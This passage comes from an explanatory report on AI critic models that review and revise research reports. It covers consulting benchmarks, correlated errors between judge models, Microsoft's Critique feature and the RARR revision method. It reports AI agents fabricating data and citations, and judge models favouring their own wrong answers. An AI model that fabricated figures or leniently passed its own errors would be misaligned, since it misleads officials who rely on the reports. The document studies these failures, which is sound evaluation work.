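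Heavy dependence on one supplier is a reason to fear longer waits, but with (b) corrected, source 2 establishes that dependence only for the largest transformers. Even for those, a 60% share doesn't prove that the other manufacturers have no spare capacity. The ministry might sensibly order spares for its largest transformers first and ask for more research on the others.

Neither correction accounts for timing. Spares ordered today would take about 120 weeks to arrive, unless the supplier gives them priority. If a unit fails in week 60, a spare that arrives in week 120 saves only 60 weeks of waiting. A spare saves the whole wait only if the unit fails after the spare has arrived, and the length of waits by then can only be forecast, because the 2025 figure may no longer apply. If waits have fallen back to 50 weeks, the break-even loss is €400,000.

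If a critic reports the break-even loss along with the evidence gap, the official can compare that loss with the real cost of an outage, which the ministry may already know.

### Consulting tasks with planted traps

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested how well AI systems do this kind of reasoning. Experts in management consulting wrote 70 tasks, each with two to four client files. They planted traps in the files, such as tables in different units, a footnote that contradicts the main text, or a calculation that needs a weighted average where a simple average looks adequate.

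Two methods of scoring applied to every answer. Task-specific yes-or-no tests called verifiers, about 15 per task, covered such matters as whether the final figure was right and whether the agent had avoided the trap. A former consultant also gave the answer 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision of execution, and format. A second consultant reviewed those scores. If $V$ is the percentage of verifiers passed and $\bar r$ the mean expert score, the combined score is

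$$\frac{1}{2}V + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar r}{3}\cdot 100,$$

and it drops to zero if any criterion scores zero. To count as acceptable, an answer needed $V$ of at least 80%, $\bar r$ of at least 2.5 and no zeros.

| Measure | o3-deep-research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Mean expert score (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| Combined score (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
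| Acceptable answers | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent produced an acceptable answer. It is clearer that all three agents did poorly than which of them did best. The differences in their numbers of acceptable answers are well within chance, and parts of the appendix rank them in the opposite order, apparently because those parts describe an earlier run with fewer tasks. All three are older than the best models of late 2026, but newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

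One of the consulting tasks closely resembles the transformer decision. A fashion company has to ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam, either under a fixed contract at $2,200 each or on the spot market at $1,100 each plus fuel. The shipment takes 8,100 tons of fuel, or 1.8 tons per container. The company's policy file contains a placeholder price of $400 a ton but requires the current market price. The placeholder gives a spot cost of $8.19 million, below the $9.9 million contract. At $620 a ton, the spot cost is $9.97 million, and the contract is cheaper.

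Several agents used the placeholder and recommended the wrong option. A critic that only checked whether the number appeared in the cited file would have approved it. To catch the error, the critic had to read the rest of the policy and repeat the calculation. It should also have calculated the break-even price, which is about $611 a ton. Asthana and colleagues put the market price at about $600 to $650 in mid-2026, so the right recommendation could change within weeks, and an official advised to sign the fixed contract would want to know that.

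In another task, an Indian maker of car parts wants 10% of the EU market within five years, or about 43.5 billion rupees in sales. A note in a spreadsheet restricts the company to exports. An agent that overlooks the note may cite only accurate facts and still recommend entering the market through a factory or a joint venture, when the right answer is to stay out.

The answer key for this task itself relies on an expert's estimates that the company can win at most 5% of sales to car manufacturers and 15% of the replacement-parts market, which together come to 3,050 crore. But the company would need about 30% of the replacement-parts market to reach its target, twice the estimate, so the recommendation would hold even if that estimate were fairly far off. A critic can do this calculation without knowing the true share.

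Asthana and colleagues also had a language model sort the experts' comments by type of failure. By its count, errors that spread through a calculation appeared in 96 of the 210 answers, fabricated data in 81, missed traps in 47 and invented citations in only 23. These counts are rough, since a simpler pattern-matching program often assigned different labels, but they suggest that a critic checking only references would miss many of these failures.

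### Can models tell which proposal is better?

Finding a wrong fuel price is a different ability from judging whether a whole plan is good. *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests the second ability on AI safety research proposals. Its subject is very different from transformers, but the task is similar because both involve choosing between plans when nobody knows which would work.

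Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

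The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Fable 5 was only narrowly above the 50% that guessing would give, and chance could explain every other model's score. With so few pairs, and some proposals appearing in up to ten of them, small differences between models mean little, but every model scored well below the experts' 77%.

Two biases in the models would cause problems in a critic. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A critic that is given the ministry's original request might likewise favour a recommendation because it answers the request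 directly.

The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, hardly better than chance. Using recordings of the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to a misreading and 9% to ignorance of earlier work, both of which a critic could help to correct. But 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what matters in a proposal. In those cases, neither researcher had necessarily made a mistake.

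A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. That seems right but incomplete. A critic with the full sources and an hour of computing time might do better, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the preferred research would have succeeded.

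Models do much better when they get feedback from real results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) let models design a series of AI research experiments, and a separate program ran them and returned the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the compute. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. A critic of strategic advice rarely gets the kind of feedback Sherburn's models had. A ministry deciding how large a reserve to hold, for example, will not learn for years whether it chose the right size.

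*TASTE* is good evidence against letting a critic rewrite a recommendation because it prefers another one. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can find a missing premise or a wrong calculation, since no model in the test had to identify a specific flaw.

### Should a critic attack the reasoning?

Some designers would confine a critic to claims that it can check against a passage or recompute. A person can audit those findings quickly, unlike a judgement such as "the recommendation seems weak", which the results from *TASTE* give little reason to trust. Some evidence also suggests that checkable tests catch much of what experts dislike. In the consulting benchmark, the share of verifiers passed and the mean expert score had a rank correlation of 0.80. Twelve answers passed at least 80% of the verifiers and had exactly one weak criterion, which was execution in five cases, data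 in four, format in three and analytical rigour in none.

But many of those verifiers tested calculations and traps, which go well beyond ordinary citation checking. They also depended on an expert who already knew the answer, and a critic of a new report has no known answer to check against. Even so, 30 of the 59 answers that passed at least 80% of the verifiers did not meet the overall standard.

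The argument for having the critic challenge a report's reasoning is that the most expensive errors are often there. If the ministry orders unnecessary transformers because nobody asked what an outage costs, an accurate citation for delivery times does not prevent the waste. If the critic checks only sourced facts, the official may also take a clean set of citations as approval of the advice.

Bad objections can also do harm, and a model can find something to object to in any plan. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to separate good objections from bad ones. Experts rated 951 critiques of argumentative texts on, among other things, whether their claims were correct, how central the issue was to the text, and how successfully they attacked it. "The report omits where the ministry would store the spares" is correct but probably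 not central. "The report gives no cost for an outage" is correct and central, because a low enough cost would overturn the recommendation.

The second position is better on what a critic should examine, and the first is right about what a reviser should change without asking. If the critic finds a wrong sum or an ignored restriction, it can demonstrate the error, and the reviser can correct the text. A missing premise requires more research or a question to the official. If the critic only weighs cost against risk differently, the reviser should leave the recommendation unchanged and state the assumption beside it.

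### Whether review leads to better decisions

All these tests score documents or judgments, but the ministry cares whether it ends up with the right number of transformers. There is little evidence on that. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in intelligence work with public sources, a field whose reports also exist to inform decisions. Most of the studies concerned collecting and analysing information, and far fewer covered verification, reporting or decision support. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate across a whole system built for this work. It reported 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

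The survey also suggests that high scores on convenient tests may not carry over to real work. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, against an average of 72% for human experts, but when another study had models follow an analyst's actual workflow, none wrote reports of acceptable quality. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that analysts should remain responsible for verification and decision support. Their survey may have missed relevant work because its curators chose what to include, but a critic's good score on isolated claims still isn't enough to infer that it improves decisions.

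*Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment closer to the decision. It randomly assigned 976 managers to work on a strategic problem alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system of three AI assistants that help the user form and test a theory of how a strategy creates value. All the managers first learned the same method, then wrote a theory and revised it. Experts rated the results.

GPT-4o improved quality modestly on average. Aristotle produced no average gain, although experienced managers improved with it without becoming overconfident. Highly educated participants, such as those with PhDs, became more confident without producing better theories, especially with Aristotle. Managers in both AI groups raised their estimates of success more than those who worked alone.

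This matters for critics because review also changes how much people trust a plan. An official who learns that an AI has checked the transformer report may order the reserve with more confidence, even if the check covered only delivery times. The experiment can't establish how large that effect would be, because its managers developed their own strategies instead of reading a finished report, GPT-4o is an old model, and an expert's rating of a strategy is not the same as its success.

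A more direct trial would give some officials the original transformer report and others a reviewed version. The experimenters would fix the failure rates and outage costs in advance so that they could calculate the right number of spares to buy. They could then compare how many spares each group bought and how confident its members were.

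## What makes a critic independent of the writer

A critic is independent of the writer to the extent that the two make mistakes on different claims. This matters because a critic improves a report only by catching errors that the writer missed. Suppose the writer turned "50 to 120 weeks" into "tripled" because it often gets ratios wrong. A critic with the same weakness can open source 1, read both figures and still pass claim (a).

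Designers have four main ways to make a critic more independent of the writer. They can start the critic in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the draft. They can use a model from a different family, usually one from a different company. They can change which sources the critic sees, or the reward it receives for approving or rejecting a claim. None of these guarantees independence. Models from rival companies, for example, may have learned the same false statistic from the same web pages. Two sessions of one model may also make mistakes in different sentences, so the only way to tell whether a critic is independent is to count the errors that it and the writer each miss.

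### What shared misses cost

Suppose three critics each miss 30% of the errors in a draft, and a person checks every claim that at least one of them flags. An error survives only if all three miss it. If their misses are statistically independent, meaning that one critic missing an error doesn't change how likely the others are to miss it, then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of errors survive. If all three miss the same errors, 30% survive, the same as with one critic.

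The benefit also depends on how the pipeline combines the verdicts. The following table adds an invented false-alarm rate of 10% per critic and treats false alarms as independent whenever misses are:

| Who must flag a claim | Errors missed | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One critic working alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three independent critics | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three independent critics | 21.6% | 2.8% |
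| Three identical critics, under either rule | 30% | 10% |

Requiring a majority vote loses most of the protection against missed errors, while acting on any single flag keeps that protection but nearly triples the false alarms.

Real critics fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

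$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two critics that each miss 30% of errors will both miss 9% of them when $\rho = 0$, 16.6% when $\rho = 0.36$, and 30% when $\rho = 1$. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the shared misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one critic with a better one that misses only 20% would reduce them to 12.6%. A developer who picks a second critic only because it is different may therefore lose more from its higher miss rate than they gain from the lower correlation.

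### A fresh context

A model that reviews its report in the same conversation still has its notes, reasoning and wording in its context. In 2023, Huang and colleagues studied whether models in this situation could correct themselves without outside feedback. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarizes the study and reports that accuracy fell, so the models must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

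In Chain-of-Verification, a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues from the same year, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft to match those answers. For claim (a), a good question would be "How long did delivery take in 2021 and in 2025?" A model that can't see the word "tripled" has to work out the change for itself. But the same model wrote the draft, and if it answers from memory, it can repeat a false belief as easily as it could with the draft in view.

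Song's own experiment suggests that a fresh context helps a critic only a little, if at all. It used 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6 (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them either in the original conversation or in a new session that contained only the text. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference well within chance. A second round of review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new session.

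The two kinds of review also caught many of the same errors. Of the errors that either one caught, 59.9% were caught by both, about the same overlap as between two sessions under identical conditions. The comparison is limited because the new session also lacked the user's original request, and Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against raw model output. Still, it gives no evidence that removing the conversation changed which errors Claude overlooked.

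A second pass by the same model can help for other reasons. *VeriHarness* (2026), which studies verification of long tasks, lists several. The verifier has a finished text and a narrower job, can look up one doubtful claim in the source, and can compare several drafts and investigate where they differ. These advantages come from the work the second pass does, and a writer could gain some of them by checking more carefully.

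Many newer models already check their own work while answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect this is why a separate round of self-checking adds almost nothing for the newer models.

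### A model from a different family

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

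Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to citation checking than multiple-choice questions are: deciding whether one short text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of texts, and each disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to get fewer than one pair wrong together, but they did so on 51. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

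Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

This number can't rise above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many similar judges a designer adds. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. A third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, so a critic's ordinary cases should be easier. But the judges shared a habit that would matter in any report. On the pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction". A whole panel might therefore tell the reviser that source 2 refutes claim (b) when the source neither supports nor refutes it.

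Choosing a critic from a different model family than the writer makes their errors less correlated, but perhaps not by enough to matter. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. These figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Written verdicts might show a different pattern.

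The two models in that test judged claims that neither had written. Model family seems to matter more when a critic judges the writer's own output. Lu and colleagues had 37 models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. Stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

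Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output self-preference. It can arise from shared mistakes, even without a preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer correct whenever it matched their own. These judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because the models shared their mistakes. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A critic that relies on its own knowledge instead of the source could reject a correct claim in the same way.

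When critics from different families are compared, one may also do better because it is a better model or because the writer's errors are easy to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, probably because those errors were harder to spot, not because Gemini favored its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker from a third family, could not reliably identify the stronger models' errors.

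To separate these effects, an experimenter can have two writers and two critics in every combination. Suppose they miss the following shares of the writers' errors (the numbers are invented):

| | Critic A (same model as writer A) | Critic B (same model as writer B) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 40% | 25% |
| Writer B | 30% | 25% |

Critic B misses 10 points fewer than critic A on average across the two writers. Using a different model from the writer prevents another 5 points of misses, which is half the difference between the sum of the two same-model cells and the sum of the two mixed cells, or $\frac{1}{2}[(40+25)-(25+30)]$. Someone who tested only writer A would see a 15-point drop and wrongly attribute all of it to using a different model.

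*Verification Mirage* (2026) applies a statistical version of this comparison to questions about medical images. Every verifier accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. This is good evidence that a critic using a different model from the writer has an advantage beyond its general ability, at least on short questions with known answers.

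Evidence on longer texts is weaker. In Song's experiment, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. Much of this advantage may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models, since GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself and Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors to its 82 on the 145 for which Song could compare them. The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, but would have missed only about 54 if the two models' misses were independent.

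Song also found that Claude reviewed code better than the outside models did, but on tutorials, which are more like reports, all six set-ups with outside models beat all four with Claude. The scoring program may have undercounted Claude's successes, because it matched findings partly by Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. In 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers, the reviewing model had apparently dismissed a tool or feature as nonexistent because it hadn't heard of it. A critic of the transformer report could likewise reject a claim about a factory that opened after the critic's training ended, unless it read the source.

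### Access to the sources

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that deliberately gives its reviewers different information. The idea comes from institutions such as auditing and blind peer review, which separate duties instead of relying on everyone to be trustworthy. The Composer agent writes a document from a set of sources. The Corroborator receives the draft and the sources, and rejects the draft if it contains any unsupported claim. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which receives only the text and the assignment. It scores the draft from 0 to 100 and usually returns anything below 85. The software gives the Critic no function for retrieving the sources, so it couldn't consult them even if instructed to.

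The reason for withholding the sources is that a reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may overlook gaps in how the draft presents it. A reviewer with only the text is in the position of an official reading the report for the first time. Applied to the transformer draft, the division would work roughly as follows:

| Problem | Reviewer with the sources | Reviewer without them |
|---|---|---|
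| The draft turns 50 to 120 weeks into "tripled" | Can catch it | Cannot, unless the draft also gives the figures |
| The draft applies 60% to all large transformers | Can catch it | Cannot |
| "Two-year reserve" has no definition | May fill in a meaning from the sources | Can catch it |
| The recommendation ignores the cost of an outage | May miss it while checking citations | Can catch it |
| A surprising figure is true | Can confirm it | Cannot tell it from an invented one |

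The Corroborator made some perceptive objections. In one draft, the Composer wrote that the agents routinely consulted earlier work, when a user had directed the system to do so on a single occasion. The Corroborator rejected this generalisation, which was much like the error in claim (b).

The overall numbers are less informative than they look. The Corroborator rejected 52% of 733 documents. Waites takes the even split as a sign that it was discriminating properly, but random verdicts could also split evenly, and nobody measured how many of the verdicts were right. Scores rose by about 25 points from first to final draft on 98 projects, but the system's own Critic assigned the scores, and the process was designed to continue until a draft reached the threshold. Every agent ran on a Claude 4.5 model, and there was no comparison group without the separation. The system also drafted the paper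 about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites reasonably presents the results as grounds for a controlled experiment.

Jeffries's test on the historical archive is stronger evidence that access matters, because the verifiers caught the false answers only once they had a complete description of the search results. With the incomplete description, all three models missed the false answers because they had the same evidence, so adding a fourth model would probably not have helped. A ministry that buys a critic from another company could easily lose the benefit of its independence by giving it the writer's notes.

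A designer might also withhold the user's request, so that the critic judges the text on its merits. In Song's experiment this raised the scores of two Gemini reviewers by two to three points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. Song didn't test whether those differences exceed chance. Withholding the request could be a serious drawback for a strategic report, because a critic without the ministry's request can't detect that the report answers a different question.

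### Different incentives

A human auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient. A critic model can be biased in a similar way by what its training or its place in the pipeline rewards. For example, approving a draft might end the job, or the model's developer might have trained it to produce many objections whether or not they are sound.

Waites argues that the Corroborator has no stake in the draft's success, but doesn't test whether that makes it stricter. The best illustration concerns the writer, the Composer, which had to summarise a body of literature using only a list of search results. The Corroborator rejected its first two attempts. The third was an honest list of the papers, which the Critic gave 28 points because it wasn't the summary requested. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and proposed four alternatives, which earned 85 points.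 The scoring rule made honesty the best option, but the system also had access to papers about institutional design that may have suggested the refusal. An experiment on critics would keep the model and the evidence fixed and vary only what the critic gains from its verdict.

### Microsoft's Critique

The main deployed example is Critique, a feature of Researcher, the deep research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft announced it on 30 March 2026 in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). One model plans the work, searches and drafts the report, and a second reviews the draft for reliable sources, completeness and evidence for its key claims. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

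The announcement describes a review that strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But the reviewer also produces the improved version, and revising can damage passages that were correct. The announcement doesn't mention a list of findings that a user could compare with the changes.

The division of labour has not changed since the launch. As of September 2026, users still had to belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and their administrator had to allow Anthropic's models. Where those models are enabled, Critique runs by default, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. General release is planned for December 2026, according to an August update to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM558538* (2026).

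Microsoft tested the feature on DRACO, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity. To build it, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (*DRACO*, 2026) started with 1,000 difficult requests that people had made to Perplexity's research agent, judging difficulty by signs that users were dissatisfied with the answers. They removed personal details, made the requests more specific and demanding, and selected 100 tasks from ten fields, including finance, law and medicine. Twenty-six experts helped write the marking schemes, which average about 39 criteria per task. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, 22% breadth and depth of analysis, 14% presentation and 12% citations.

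A judge model marks whether the report meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met divided by the sum of all positive weights, limited to between 0% and 100%. Negative weights penalise faults such as dangerous medical advice, but on average only 0.4 of the 20.5 accuracy criteria per task are negative. A report therefore earns accuracy points mainly by including the facts that the experts expected, and a false claim that no criterion covers does not lower the score.

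Microsoft reports two comparisons, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Researcher with Critique against | What differs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole product | 7.0 overall |
| Researcher with a single model | A second pass and a second model | 3.33 for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation, 2.58 for factual accuracy |

The 7.0-point lead has a standard error of 1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perplexity's agent had scored 50.4 with this judge, which puts Critique at about 57.4. The second comparison is more relevant to the value of a critic, although the announcement doesn't make its units clear. *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* (Smith, 2026) gives the same gains as 32% for breadth and 46% for presentation. Those percentages imply starting values of about 10 and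 7 points, which makes sense if each category contributes part of a total out of 100. If so, the three gains add up to about nine points, and Researcher without Critique would have scored around 48 or less, slightly below Perplexity's agent.

About half of the criteria concern accuracy, but they account for less than a third of those nine points. This comparison is rough because the criteria have different weights, but it suggests that the reviewer did at least as much to broaden and organise reports as to correct them. Adding missing angles is useful to a ministry, but it is close to what a second author does, and it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have changed "tripled".

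OpenAI made both the judge and the model that writes the drafts, so self-preference could have affected the result. It is somewhat reassuring that Zhong and colleagues found that three different judges ranked the systems in much the same order. But the judges' scores differed greatly. For the same reports, GPT-5.2 gave Perplexity's agent 50.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5. A seven-point gain under one judge might therefore be larger or smaller under another.

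Neither of Microsoft's comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model. The single-model version of Researcher lacked both the second model and the second pass, and the announcement includes no test in which GPT reviews its own draft in a fresh session. Claude may have helped because it fails on different claims from GPT, because it was the stronger model, or because any careful second pass would have improved the draft. Song's experiment is a closer comparison because Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewed the same texts with the same request. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% and Claude 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also differ in ability and ran under different system instructions, and Song acknowledges that none of the experiment's comparisons isolates the effect of independence.

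Microsoft launched a second feature, Council, alongside Critique. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and where they differ. The differences show the reader what to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models may have relied on the same faulty source. If both had found a trade publication's version of KPMG's false case studies, for example, they would agree, and an official would still have to trace the story back to the organisation it describes.

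## Revising a report without losing what was right

After the critic reports an error, the reviser has to remove it without damaging the text around it. For example, deleting the claim that transformer delivery times tripled would remove both the error and the ministry's best reason to think about spare transformers.

### Six repairs

| Repair | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | The source contradicts the claim and contains the right fact | Replace "tripled" with the two figures |
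| Find a better source | The claim is probably true, but the cited page doesn't support it | Cite the vaccine trial instead of the ophthalmology article |
| Add missing evidence | A conclusion needs a premise that the report never establishes | Look up how often transformers fail |
| Narrow the claim | The source supports it for fewer cases | Limit the 60% to the largest units |
| Mark it as unsupported | A search found nothing, and a decision depends on the claim | Tell the official that the cost of an outage is unknown |
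| Delete it | The claim has no support, and nothing else in the report depends on it | Remove an untraceable figure from a background paragraph |

Searching takes more work than rewording, so a reviser may narrow or delete a claim that one more search would have supported. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) presents an AI system for biological research. When a reviewer finds too little support for a claim, the main agent either returns to the data and the literature or narrows the claim. *EviGraph* (2026), which presents another research system, instructs the writer to omit or narrow any unsupported statement. That is reasonable for a paper about an experiment, because the writer already has the results. A ministry's report draws on the open web, where the missing source may well exist, so the system should search first.

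Deleting an unsupported claim is risky when a recommendation depends on it. The recommendation would stay in the report, but the official could no longer see the assumption behind it. It is then more useful to mark the claim as unsupported.

The reviser can also reject a mistaken finding and leave the wording as it is.

### Repairing the transformer passage

Source 1 contradicts "tripled" and gives the right figures, so the reviser corrects claim (a). "More than doubled" would also be true, but the official needs the 120 weeks to work out the size of the reserve. For claim (b), the reviser can narrow the statement at once to match source 2. It could also look for a figure that covers all large transformers, which is worth doing if the reserve would include smaller units. With the first option, the passage becomes:

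> (a) Delivery times for large power transformers rose from 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2025 (source 1). (b) One supplier makes 60% of the largest units (source 2). (c) The ministry should therefore order a two-year reserve. [Open: the report has no source for failure rates or the cost of an outage.]

After correcting (a), the reviser has to check the rest of the report, because long reports often repeat their main figures. "Tripled" may also appear in the summary, a chart title and a later paragraph about the budget. The reviser also has to recheck claim (c), because a shorter wait can mean that a spare no longer pays for itself. Otherwise, the revised report could keep a recommendation that its own figures no longer justify.

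### RARR and evidence-based revision

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for revising a finished text to fit evidence. An earlier system had already corrected single sentences this way. RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, works on longer passages from any language model, in four steps:

1. **Query.** A model writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. If the passage says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes, one question is how often nostrils switch.
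2. **Retrieval.** The system searches Google for each question, fetches five pages, cuts them into extracts of up to four sentences, and keeps the most relevant extract.
3. **Agreement.** A model works out what answer the passage implies and what answer the extract implies. Here the answers are 45 minutes and about two hours, so they disagree.
4. **Edit.** Only after a disagreement does a model identify the wrong words and rewrite them. The software rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

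The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for each extract, then attaches up to five extracts to the revised passage as evidence.

The agreement step prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, the editor put "ballast water" into a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved page said that ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species in general, but it didn't mention this starfish.

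Gao and colleagues score a revision on two measures. Attribution $A$ is the share of sentences in the revised text that the attached evidence fully supports. Preservation $P$ compares the revised text $y$ with the original $x$:

$$P = I(x,y)\cdot \max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if human annotators judge that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn $x$ into $y$.

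Attribution alone would be easy to cheat. An editor could replace the whole passage with a retrieved document, which supports itself perfectly. The overall score is therefore the harmonic mean,

$$F = \frac{2AP}{A+P}.$$

The harmonic mean of an attribution score of 0.9 and a preservation score of 0.5 is $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$, a little below the ordinary average of 0.7. It falls further below the average as the two scores move apart, and a revision with perfect attribution and no preservation scores zero. But swapping the two scores doesn't change the result, so a revision with attribution of 0.5 and preservation of 0.9 also scores 0.64, even though half of its sentences lack support. An official would probably prefer the first version.

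A more serious weakness of edit distance is that it measures changes in characters, not meaning. Inserting "not" before "order" in claim (c) reverses the recommendation but changes only 4 of 55 characters, for a score of 93%. The correct repair to (a) needs 24 changes to a sentence of 70 characters and scores only 66%. Human annotators would catch the reversed recommendation and set $I$ to zero, but Gao and colleagues used edit distance alone as their automatic measure during development. Developers who do the same would reward the wrong edit. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses a better method for this purpose, in which a model lists the claims in the original paragraph, then records whether the rewrite keeps, strengthens or weakens each one.

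RARR left most texts recognisable. The following results are for answers to factual questions by PaLM, a Google model of the time:

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC, the earlier single-sentence system | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| LaMDA, a dialogue model with search | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

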